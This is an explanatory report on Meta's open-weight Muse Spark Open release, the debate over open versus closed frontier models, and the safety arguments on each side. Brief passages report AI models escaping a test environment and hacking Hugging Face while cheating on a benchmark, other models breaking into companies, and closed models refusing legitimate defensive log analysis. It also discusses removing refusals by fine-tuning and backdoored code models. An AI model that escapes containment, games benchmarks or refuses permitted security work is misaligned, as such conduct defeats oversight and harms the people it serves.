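# Releasing the weights of frontier AI models: Meta's case for openness and the security objection

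## What releasing a model's weights means

A large language model is a computer program that writes answers, essays and working software by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its behaviour depends mostly on its weights and very little on code written by programmers. The weights are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that the developer's machines adjust little by little during training until the model predicts text well. The weights and the model's published design (how many layers of arithmetic it has and how they connect) are enough to run it. Training takes a great deal of money and hardware, but it produces a set of files that are easy to copy.

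The companies that train these models disagree about whether to publish their weights. Meta argues that publishing them spreads the benefits of AI and keeps power from concentrating. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have warned, in different ways, that nobody can take published weights back or police their use. The disagreement is mostly about frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability available at the time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence allows. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the servers of its developer or a partner.

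TechCentral.ie's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, describes the download as "the rules that govern how an AI system behaves". That description is a bit generous, because nothing in the files reads like a rule. A single weight is a number, such as 0.0173, that means nothing apart from the billions of others.

### What a downloader can do

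An ordinary customer of a closed model sends text to a server and gets only text back. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine, even offline, so that no company sees the questions or the answers. They can also record the intermediate numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a sentence, change those numbers, and see how the output changes.

People who have the weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further. The user collects examples of the behaviour they want, such as a few thousand customer letters with good replies, then repeatedly measures how far the model's predictions are from those replies and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, because the machine has to store error signals and running averages as well as the weights. A common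 rule of thumb is 16 bytes per weight, or about 13 terabytes for a model with 816 billion weights. Low-rank adaptation needs less memory because it leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, so that the model runs on W + BA. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers, while B and A with a width of 16 hold 320,000 between them.

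Compression is simpler. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, and a user can round it to 8 or 4 bits, which shrinks the files but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The user can then share the compressed copy. For example, Unsloth compressed Meta's largest open-weight model and republished it under Meta's licence as *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A user who has the right software installed can download and start this copy with a single command.

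Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The user sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains a second model to reproduce them. Customers can do this without the weights, through a closed model's ordinary service, though the developer may notice the traffic and cut them off. A user who has downloaded the weights can do it without sending the developer any traffic. That user also gets the probability the stronger model assigned to every possible next piece of text, which provides more information for training than the single piece it produced.

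### What the developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can log requests, filter inputs and outputs, and suspend the accounts of people who misuse it. If a version has a dangerous flaw, the developer can replace it for every customer at once, or withdraw it. Measures meant to stop misuse are called safeguards. Some, such as filters, monitoring and bans, operate outside the model. The developer trains others into the weights, for example by teaching the model to refuse certain requests.

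Someone who downloads a model's weights gets only the safeguards that were trained into the model. Meta evidently agrees. When it released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, its engineers wrote in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that they had given the model extra safety training because it would have to resist misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". How well such training withstands fine-tuning is a separate question, and the same post announced tools for fine-tuning the model, available that day.

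A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to recall them, because it can delete its own download page but not the copies on other people's disks. Meta lost this ability unintentionally in 2023, when it gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model and someone put the weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, as commenters under Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source* recalled a few months later.

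A licence still binds people after they download the weights, and Meta could sue a company that openly broke its terms. That threat constrains businesses with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it does little to stop an anonymous user when Meta cannot see what they do with the model.

Permanence also means that a developer releasing a model's weights has to anticipate what people will later learn to do with them, including with fine-tuning methods and add-on tools that do not exist yet. The developer of a closed model only has to be right about the present, since it can correct a mistake later. Many users find the permanence of open weights attractive. A hospital that has built a system around a downloaded model knows that the model will behave the same way next year, and that no supplier can raise the price or switch it off.

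### Degrees of openness, and the quarrel over a name

There are several levels of access between closed and open models. Muse Spark 1.3, Meta's commercial model of September 2026, is closed. Developers reach it through Meta's own service or a reseller, and the weights stay with Meta, according to Mixpeek's *Muse Spark*, an entry in a software vendor's catalogue of models. Hosted fine-tuning is one step more open. The customer uploads examples, and the model's developer trains a private variant on its own servers. The customer can use the variant but never holds the weights, and the developer can still refuse the examples or shut the variant down.

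What people may do with open weights depends on the licence. Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let "many developers", but not all, use it for free (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta's copy on Hugging Face is also gated, as Mixpeek notes, so visitors have to accept conditions before downloading it. The smaller Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion weights, carries Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anybody use, alter and resell the work.

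Open-source AI in the strict sense is the most open form of release. People are free to use, study, change and share the model, and the developer provides what they need to do so, including the weights, the training code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled outsider to build something equivalent.

Meta has used the term "open source" more loosely from the start. It introduced Llama 2 in July 2023 as "the next generation of our open source LLM", a description that The Register's *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) quoted and rejected. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, responded with *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*. Under points 5 and 6 of that definition, a licence may not exclude particular people, groups or kinds of use, but Llama 2's licence did. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s Llama 2 license falls short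 of open source definition* (2023) reported that users could not train other language models with Llama 2, and that any product with more than 700 million monthly users needed special permission from Meta.

The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* argues that the Llama 3 licences fail the old definition of open source software, so there is no need to apply the newer, more demanding definition for AI. A reader on the Initiative's forum added that Llama 4's licence excluded Europeans.

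A second objection would remain even with a better licence. A commenter under LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), a notice on a Linux news site, compared the weights to a finished program and the training data to its source code. On that view, publishing weights alone is like giving away an app for free, which is generous but not open source. The comparison is not quite fair to Meta, because a finished program is hard to modify, whereas weights are exactly what one needs for fine-tuning. But programmers trust open-source software partly because strangers can read it and rebuild it from scratch, and strangers can do neither with an open-weight model whose training data is secret. Arguments for openness borrowed from software therefore apply only in part. LWN itself called Llama's open-source status "debatable at best" but said the model is more open than many of the alternatives, which seems about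 right.

Meta has since become more careful with these terms, though not consistently. Its October 2026 announcement uses "open-weight" in the title, but the PyTorch post of the same day calls the model "a top open source choice for safety".

### Can anyone run it? Muse Spark Open on a desk

Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as a model for the desktop. It has 816 billion weights (also called parameters), and Meta claims that two Mac Studios, Apple's most powerful desktop computers, can hold all of them with 512 gigabytes (GB) of memory each. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the model takes up 1,632 GB, so it does not fit in the two computers' combined 1,024 GB.

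At 8 bits the model takes 816 GB and fits with room to spare. Meta's announcement does not state which precision it meant. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), published the same day, reports that the model's native format is 16-bit and that Apple ran it in a 4-bit format that takes about 493 GB. Exactly 4 bits per weight would take 408 GB. The rest is presumably scaling factors stored alongside the rounded numbers, plus some weights left at higher precision. Even 493 GB is too much for one machine, because the model also needs working memory while it runs. So Meta's claim holds, but for a heavily rounded version of the model that Meta trained. Apple's tests measured speed and power consumption, not whether the rounding made the answers worse.

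A computer needs enough memory to run the model at all, and its memory bandwidth limits how fast the model runs. In *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, the programmer Willison separates two phases. The computer first reads the prompt, at a speed limited by arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

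Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights but uses only about 42 billion for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, divided into many sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token. If every token needed all the weights, the model would be too slow to be useful on a desktop. All the weights must still be in memory, since the next token may need different ones. Apple (2026) gives the memory bandwidth of the Mac Studio's top chip as 1,200 GB per second. Dividing that by the data each token needs gives an upper limit on tokens per second.

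| Bits per weight | Memory for all weights | Mac Studios needed (512 GB each) | Data read per token | Speed limit at 1,200 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,632 GB | 4 | 84 GB | 14 tokens per second |
| 8 | 816 GB | 2 | 42 GB | 29 tokens per second |
| 4 (Apple's version) | 493 GB | 2 | about 25 GB | 47 tokens per second |

These limits apply when the machines take turns, with one computer handling the first half of the layers and the other the second half. If every machine instead holds a slice of each layer, they can all read their slices at once, and four of them would have a limit near 190 tokens per second in the 4-bit version. Apple measured just over 36 tokens per second. The bandwidth calculation is therefore only a rough guide, and passing results between the machines probably accounts for much of the gap. The measured speed is still faster than most people read, but a coding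 agent that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and code before it finishes would take nearly five minutes.

One such machine cost $22,299 and up in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, so the pair costs about $45,000 and the set of four about $89,000. A small firm could pay that, but most individuals who download the model could not afford the hardware to run it at home. Voorhees (2026), in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model*, expects such hardware to stay within enterprise budgets for now. By contrast, a compressed version of Muse Glimmer takes 18 GB and fits on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card sold to gamers, according to LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026).

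Rented servers narrow the difference a good deal. Meta named seven companies that offered Muse Spark Open over the internet from the first day, and NVIDIA's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta’s Muse Spark Open* (2026) covers running it on NVIDIA's data-centre racks. Customers of a hosting company need no hardware, but the company can monitor and ban them much as a closed developer would. Someone who rents bare machines by the hour and loads their own copy keeps nearly all the freedoms of a downloader, including fine-tuning, without buying hardware. The cost of hardware therefore keeps out casual users more than determined ones, whether they are the start-ups Meta hopes to help or the attackers its critics worry about.

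### From LLaMA to Muse Spark Open

The main parties are Meta under Mark Zuckerberg, its American rivals Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the Open Source Initiative, and Chinese developers of open-weight models such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in early 2023. In July 2023 Meta offered Llama 2 for download and commercial use, and in July 2024 Zuckerberg declared open-source AI "the path forward". On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which *Life After Llama* described as a pivot away from open weights. On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, along with an essay by Zuckerberg calling for wide distribution of superintelligence. It published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026.

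## Meta's case for open release

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued for openness at length twice. *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter released with the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024, is mostly about industry. Zuckerberg argued that open models would overtake closed ones, help smaller companies and free Meta from dependence on its rivals. *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published on 10 August 2026, is mostly about who will control superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, which Zuckerberg by then expected people to have within a few years. In both texts he also argues that openness makes AI safer. Those arguments need separate treatment because a policy that helps start-ups can still be dangerous.

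### The Linux precedent

In the 1980s and early 1990s, computer makers such as Sun and IBM each sold their own closed version of Unix, an operating system for powerful machines. Linux, a free system that anyone could alter, later displaced nearly all of them. In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that developers first chose Linux because it was cheap and they could change it, and that their additions eventually made it more capable and more secure than any closed Unix. Linux now runs most cloud servers and phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to follow the same course, with many outside developers building tools, cutting running costs and tuning chips for a shared family of models.

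The comparison with Linux works well for tools. Apple, NVIDIA and Unsloth did work on Muse Spark Open that a company selling a closed model mostly has to do itself. Customers can also move an open-weight model between hosting companies, much as they can move a Linux system between cloud providers.

Open-source collaboration works less well for the model itself. A programmer who finds a bug in Linux can usually identify the faulty lines and submit a correction, which a maintainer merges into the version everyone gets if it is sound. Someone who finds a fault in a model can share a prompt that triggers it, but can rarely say which of the model's billions of numbers are responsible. Fixing the fault takes further training, which may disturb other behaviour, and there is no established way to combine thousands of outsiders' fine-tuned copies into one better model. The large improvements come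 from the developer's next training run. Meta's capital spending was $31 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Meta's quarterly results (2026), and no volunteer project could pay for anything similar.

Open-weight models also differ from open-source software in how updates work, and this is probably the most important difference for safety. Nobody can recall old copies of Linux or of a released model. But a company running a flawed version of Linux is the likely victim of the flaw, so it installs the patch. If a model's flaw is that it will help people write malware, the person running it may benefit from the flaw and so have no reason to switch to a safer version. In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg attributes the security of open-source software partly to users who "easily upgrade to the latest most secure versions". Such upgrades protect honest users of open-weight models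 but don't stop dishonest users from keeping the old version.

Zuckerberg also predicted in 2024 that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from the following year. Instead, Meta fell behind Anthropic and OpenAI and turned to a closed model, Muse Spark, which still trailed theirs in coding, reasoning and writing in August 2026, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Other developers' open-weight models did better. By July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, rivalled the best American models, as Forlini reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Open models therefore came close to the frontier, as Zuckerberg expected, but Meta was not in the lead. It is also unclear whether a community of outside developers brought them there,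 because the US government accuses Moonshot of having trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of a closed Anthropic model, which Moonshot denies.

### Cheap tools, and who pays for them

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that companies using open weights keep their data to themselves and are not subject to a supplier's prices or changes. He said running the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about half as much as using GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. Companies that build products on other developers' models tend to agree. Michele Catasta, president of one such company, Replit, told Forlini that Chinese open models could "apply some price pressure" at a time when everybody was spending heavily on AI.

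Zuckerberg also wanted to keep Meta from depending on a rival's AI. He wrote that Apple's fees and rules had long limited what Meta could offer on the iPhone. Publishing Llama would protect Meta only if many other companies used it, because their tools and chip designs would keep Llama competitive. In his account, Meta would also lose little by giving a model away. Competitors would soon match any single model, and Meta, unlike OpenAI or Anthropic, did not depend on selling access to models.

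Critics use the last point against Meta. Advertising brought in $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or nearly 98%. Cheap AI improves the products in which Meta sells advertisements, and it cuts into the income of rivals that sell AI directly. PPC Land, a trade site for advertisers, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the 2026 essay and none of "advertising". Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that strongly supports open-source AI, suspects that Meta is copying Google's strategy with the Android phone system, which is to win the market with free software and then add parts that the company controls and users cannot easily leave.

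*Superintelligence is a dragon*, by a Platformer columnist who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, links each of the essay's policy proposals to Meta's interests. Faster approval of data centres would help Meta build them. Looser rules on training data would help it against the writers and artists suing it, and legal protection for distillation would let it train on the outputs of stronger rivals' models.

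Meta has never hidden that open release serves its own interests. Zuckerberg in effect replied in 2024 that this self-interest makes the promise believable, because a company that does not sell models can afford to give them away. That was a fair answer at the time, but Meta weakened it in July 2026 when it began selling access to Muse Spark. Meta's developer site lists prices starting at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Willison noticed that customers who let Meta use their data to improve its products pay only $0.10 and $0.20. These sales are probably still tiny beside advertising. But advertising money can fund a cheap closed model as well as a free open one, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes that money as a structural advantage over labs that depend on selling access.

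A self-interested argument can still be sound, and companies that sell closed models have just as clear an interest in the opposite conclusion. Meta's motive matters mainly for the promise that open weights make developers independent. A start-up that builds on Meta's weights can keep the copy it has, but it relies on Meta for the next one, which Meta will publish only if doing so suits it. Linux, by contrast, has no single owner who could make that decision for everyone. In April 2026 Meta launched its best model as a closed model, and Llama users had no new Meta model to download until August. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta returned to openness partly to regain momentum and reassure investors, and those reasons could easily change again.

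### The danger of concentrated power

In the 2026 essay Zuckerberg argues that even a careful developer couldn't build one superintelligence that is good for everybody, because people want different things and any single system would have to put some people's values above others'. He thinks competing people and institutions keep one another in check, as they do in a democracy or a market, so the safest course is to give superintelligence to everyone. He considers it most dangerous for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

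Zuckerberg supports broad access with three thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He reasons the same way about a business and a hacker with superintelligence. All three compare a single owner with everybody. PPC Land points out that this skips the case in between, where access is broad but unequal. That case is also the most likely, since a person with a laptop and a company with a data centre can download the same weights and get very different amounts of work out of them. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls the argument a false choice, because governments could also regulate risky uses, require independent audits or make companies liable for harm.

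The argument also conflates using a model with holding its weights. The thought experiments don't require anyone to download a model. Most of the distribution Zuckerberg promises would run through Meta's own servers, with free agents for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. The essay's only commitment on weights is that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon". Somebody could accept every step of the balance-of-power argument and still conclude that the world needs several competing companies with cheap closed services.

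Open weights add protection against concentrated power because nobody can take them away. Forlini reported that in June 2026, two months before the essay, the Trump administration effectively forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market, citing security concerns. Customers who had built on them had no copy of their own to fall back on. The permanence of open weights also worries people who think some models should come off the market.

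Fight for the Future shares Zuckerberg's fear of centralisation but disagrees with his proposed remedy. Matt Lane, its senior policy counsel, said that if everybody who uses AI runs a system designed by Meta, "then we will have lost", even if that system is fully open source. On this view, power is spread out only when many unrelated developers make the models, and many copies of one model would not be enough.

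Other critics think Zuckerberg is worried about the wrong danger. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to help bring about a pause in advanced AI development. In Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026), Aguirre pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thinks that it or anyone could control something far more capable. This objection applies to closed developers too, and a pause would also stop them. Platformer's columnist grants that concentrated power is frightening but objects that Zuckerberg has turned AI safety into a question of who holds the systems, when nobody can yet reliably control them.

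On control, Zuckerberg argues that people will not hand sensitive tasks to an agent that acts against them, so if billions of people come to use personal agents, developers must have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This inference is weak, because wide use shows only that people find a product useful and have not yet noticed it hurting them badly. Billions of people took up Facebook and Instagram, and claims that these services harm children reached the courts only years later. A criminal would also want an agent that faithfully serves its user. Zuckerberg allows for this with "important legal and safety boundaries", but anyone who has the weights can try to remove those boundaries through further training.

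### Scrutiny, stronger defenders and cyber tools for all

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg divided the harms of AI into unintended and intended ones. Unintended harm includes a model giving bad health advice and, in more speculative cases, pursuing a goal in a way nobody wanted. Zuckerberg argued that openness helps prevent unintended harm because many more people can examine the system. This is the best of the safety arguments. Outsiders who hold the weights can study a model's inner workings without the developer's permission and publish results the developer would rather not see. Users who learn that a model gives dangerous medical advice will want to stop using it or repair it, so in this case their interests match the public's.

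But scrutiny of this kind starts after release. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program normally tell its maintainers privately and publish only once there is a patch. With open weights, people who prefer the old version can keep using it after the model is patched. Open release also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for flaws. The Heartbleed flaw sat for two years in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption program that much of the web relied on, before researchers found it in 2014.

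Zuckerberg argued that if everybody has roughly the same models, governments and large institutions can keep intentional misuse in check because they can run the models on far more computing power than criminals can. His evidence in the 2024 letter was Meta's experience with its social networks, where its large AI systems catch attackers who use smaller ones. That setting favours the defender, because Meta can see what happens on its own platform and delete accounts, and a single failure usually does limited damage. Meta has none of those advantages against somebody running a downloaded model offline.

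The argument can hold even if defence costs more than attack, as long as the defenders are richer than the attackers by a wide enough margin. In an invented example, a gang can afford one serious attack and could aim it at any of 50,000 hospitals, water plants and town halls. If protecting one site costs as much as attacking one, the defenders need 50,000 times the gang's resources to protect them all. More generally, they need N × d/a times as much, where N is the number of sites, d the cost of protecting one and a the cost of attacking one.

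Defenders need a smaller margin when the sites share software, because one fix then serves many of them. If the 50,000 sites use only 200 different programs, defenders have only 200 programs to search for flaws. But someone still has to install the fixes at all 50,000 sites, and a government data centre does not help a small water plant that has no one to do it. Some defences depend very little on computing power. A new vaccine, for example, needs trials and factories, which take time however capable the model that designed it. The claim that large actors keep small ones in check is therefore plausible for some threats and weak for others.

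Two passages in the 2026 essay weaken the argument further. In one, Zuckerberg considers an AI system that improves itself and becomes so efficient that it can overpower everyone else combined with a fraction of the world's computing power. In that case, having more hardware no longer means being stronger. In the other, he proposes that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can repair critical systems before the public gets access. This seems like a good idea, but it implies that defenders need a head start, and an open release gives them none because attackers get the same model on the same day. Zuckerberg also expects that defenders will sometimes have more advanced models than the public, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the greatest danger is labs keeping powerful models to themselves.

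The newest safety argument is about computer security. Zuckerberg writes that one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, every system would become harder to break into, because the same skill is used to find holes and to close them. He says this will be "definitively true" once AI can make most of the world's code verifiably secure, meaning that programs come with checkable proof that they lack certain flaws. He may be right about the eventual outcome, but developers have to decide about releases now, while most of the world's code has no such proof.

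Zuckerberg's one current example is Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, which according to the essay used open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) gives a somewhat different account. It reports that OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, closed commercial models refused the work on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model whose supplier cannot refuse them, but one incident cannot show whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers overall.

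### Biology as an exception

In *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal op-ed of 28 July, Zuckerberg treated wide access as an answer to cyber threats, but he did not claim that it would address biological weapons. For other threats, including biological ones, he said governments and institutions should coordinate on how to deploy advanced models responsibly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

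The August essay is more detailed and somewhat less cautious. Zuckerberg calls for "additional humility", because history offers few precedents for estimating the risk. He argues that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, perhaps because cyberattacks are more profitable. He says labs should keep reducing the biological and chemical risks in their models. He also wants governments to speed up the approval of new treatments and to control dangerous physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. If harmful examples begin to appear, he writes, "then we should adjust our strategy".

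PPC Land notes that Zuckerberg sets no threshold for this and doesn't say who would decide when it has been reached. A worse problem is that waiting for the first harmful example makes sense only if the developer can then repair or withdraw the model, so the approach suits closed models much better than the open ones Zuckerberg is defending. Platformer's columnist similarly complains that Zuckerberg never explains how to handle a harm that society can't learn from by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic.

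Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so it matters a lot who makes the decision. Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and that Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. That is better than leaving the decision to one person, but Zuckerberg himself describes Meta as a founder-controlled company, and the essay gives no criteria by which outsiders could judge the directors' decisions.

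### The open letter of July 2026

Two and a half weeks before the essay, a large part of the technology industry endorsed much of the same case, as officials in the Trump administration were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, shared on X an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft also published the letter, and Meta was among the first to sign it.

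The signatories begin with the history of open-source software, then turn to cheaper tools, more competition and customers' control over their own data. They make a safety argument close to Zuckerberg's, and usefully add that outsiders may be unable to detect when a closed model fails or somebody breaks into it, and that if a whole economy relies on a handful of such models, each becomes a single point of failure.

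They acknowledge the drawbacks more openly than Zuckerberg does. They write that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of the weights on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. This argument covers only computer security. The letter does not mention biological weapons, the threat for which Zuckerberg himself looked to other measures four days later.

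Reported numbers of signatories vary widely, mainly because the list kept growing. Axios reported that "dozens" of companies signed on the first day. PPC Land's report on events up to 27 July counted 77, including Google and OpenAI, so that figure must date from after those two joined. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, posted on 2 August, gave 235, and Microsoft gave more than 270 as of 3 August. Willison's count may be a few days older than the post, since the text first went out in a newsletter, which could explain the apparent jump in a single day.

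OpenAI was not on the list Huang first shared, but it was on a longer one that Microsoft published. When TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* came out, OpenAI had signed and Google had not. Axios reported on Monday 27 July that both had joined over the weekend. OpenAI was therefore at most a few days late, and apparently signed before Google.

These two signatures are limited evidence of support for open release, because the letter does not commit any signatory to publishing weights, and OpenAI and Google still sell mostly closed models. The letter asks the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, to pay for shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may simply not want the government to decide which models companies can offer. OpenAI had just had to work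 closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol. She is equally sceptical of Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people run their own models.

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. On safety, however, he did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

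## The security objection from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

People who call open weights a security risk may fear that attackers will misuse the models, that organisations will install models with hidden flaws, that hostile states will gain power, or that the models themselves will act against their users' intentions. A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing about the others. For example, keeping Chinese models out of American offices might protect those offices, but a criminal abroad could still download the same models.

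### Four kinds of security risk

A gang might download a model, remove its refusals by fine-tuning and have it write malware. All three companies have raised the risk of such misuse. OpenAI gave it as the reason for holding back a model in 2019. Google acknowledged it in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), a post on the launch of its open-weight Gemma models. Dario Amodei lists cyberattacks and biological attacks among Anthropic's concerns.

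Hidden flaws harm the person who downloads the model. A developer could train a model to write sound code but leave a security hole whenever a request mentions a particular bank. The bank would struggle to find such a backdoor, because ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger it and inspecting the weights shows only numbers. Google comes closest to raising this risk when it promotes its own models. *Gemma 4*, its April 2026 announcement of the fourth generation of Gemma models, promises businesses and governments a "trusted, transparent foundation".

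People sometimes confuse hidden flaws in a model with data leaks. Bresnick, an analyst, told Fortune (2026) that he worried about start-ups quietly putting sensitive information into foreign models. This is a danger when the model runs on the foreign company's servers, but not when a start-up runs downloaded weights on its own machines.

Hostile states can gain either by using models that others publish or by building their own. Anthropic worries most about states building their own. OpenAI has warned about Chinese companies' alleged distillation of American models.

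The last risk, that a model acts against its user's intentions, doesn't require anyone to be malicious. Amodei mentions "serious alignment problems" alongside misuse. Google tested Gemma for autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself to other machines and keep running. If a model with published weights acted against its user's intentions, its developer could not correct every copy. But Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that closed models from both OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026.

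### Amodei's statement of 27 July 2026

Amodei wrote Anthropic's 27 July post in response to reports that the US might ban Chinese open-weight models and to accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban. He begins by denying that the company has ever asked for one.

He then calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Economists use that term for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who haven't paid. Published weights fit the definition well, since downloading them doesn't use them up and users pay only for the computing power to run them. Hardly anyone in the debate wants to publish a model they consider dangerous, so the disagreement is mostly about which models are dangerous and how a developer can tell.

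Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has. It could then gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people far more thoroughly than it can today. He writes that it does not matter whether such a government publishes its weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

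So Anthropic's biggest worry, on Amodei's own account, is not a reason to keep weights closed. Someone could connect the two by arguing that an American company which publishes a frontier model also gives it to the Chinese army, but Amodei doesn't make this argument. It would be weak against Meta anyway, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 already rivalled the best American models in July 2026 and Meta's models trailed them.

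Misuse and alignment problems are the second concern. Amodei writes that open-weight models "potentially present a higher risk" because developers struggle to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them. In a closed model these three controls back one another up, so losing several at once matters more than losing any one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that refusals stop 90 of every 100 harmful requests and monitoring catches half of the remaining ten before they do damage. Five requests then succeed, and the developer can study them and repair the model. If an attacker can train the refusals out of a downloaded copy, all 100 succeed and the developer never hears about them.

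Amodei argues that a ban on American businesses using these models would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He prefers controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He is less certain that open weights raise the risk than his critics suggest. He writes that tests should establish whether they do, and he cites research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make them safer.

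### OpenAI from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI raised the objection before Anthropic existed. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but declined to publish the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave reasons that included fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the post, as did Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It expected other researchers to be able to reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion.

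In May 2019 OpenAI began what it called a staged release of GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions and looking for misuse after each. It published the full model nine months after the first announcement. By then its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the generated text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next largest, already public, scored 6.72. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had also shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused it.

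Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, had already recreated GPT-2. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

The fears about GPT-2 look exaggerated now, but releasing it in stages was sensible. OpenAI could have stopped after any of the smaller versions, and the lack of visible misuse gave it a reason to continue. A staged release works less well if a dangerous ability first appears in the largest version, because the smaller ones then give no warning.

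In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model through its servers. OpenAI (2024), a submission to a US government inquiry into open weights, quotes the company's reasons at the time: sales would help pay for its research, and it could respond to misuse more easily than if it had published the model.

Sutskever defended the change more bluntly in March 2023, telling The Verge that on its earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong", according to Fortune (2023). He argued that publishing AI makes no sense if it is going to become extraordinarily powerful, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

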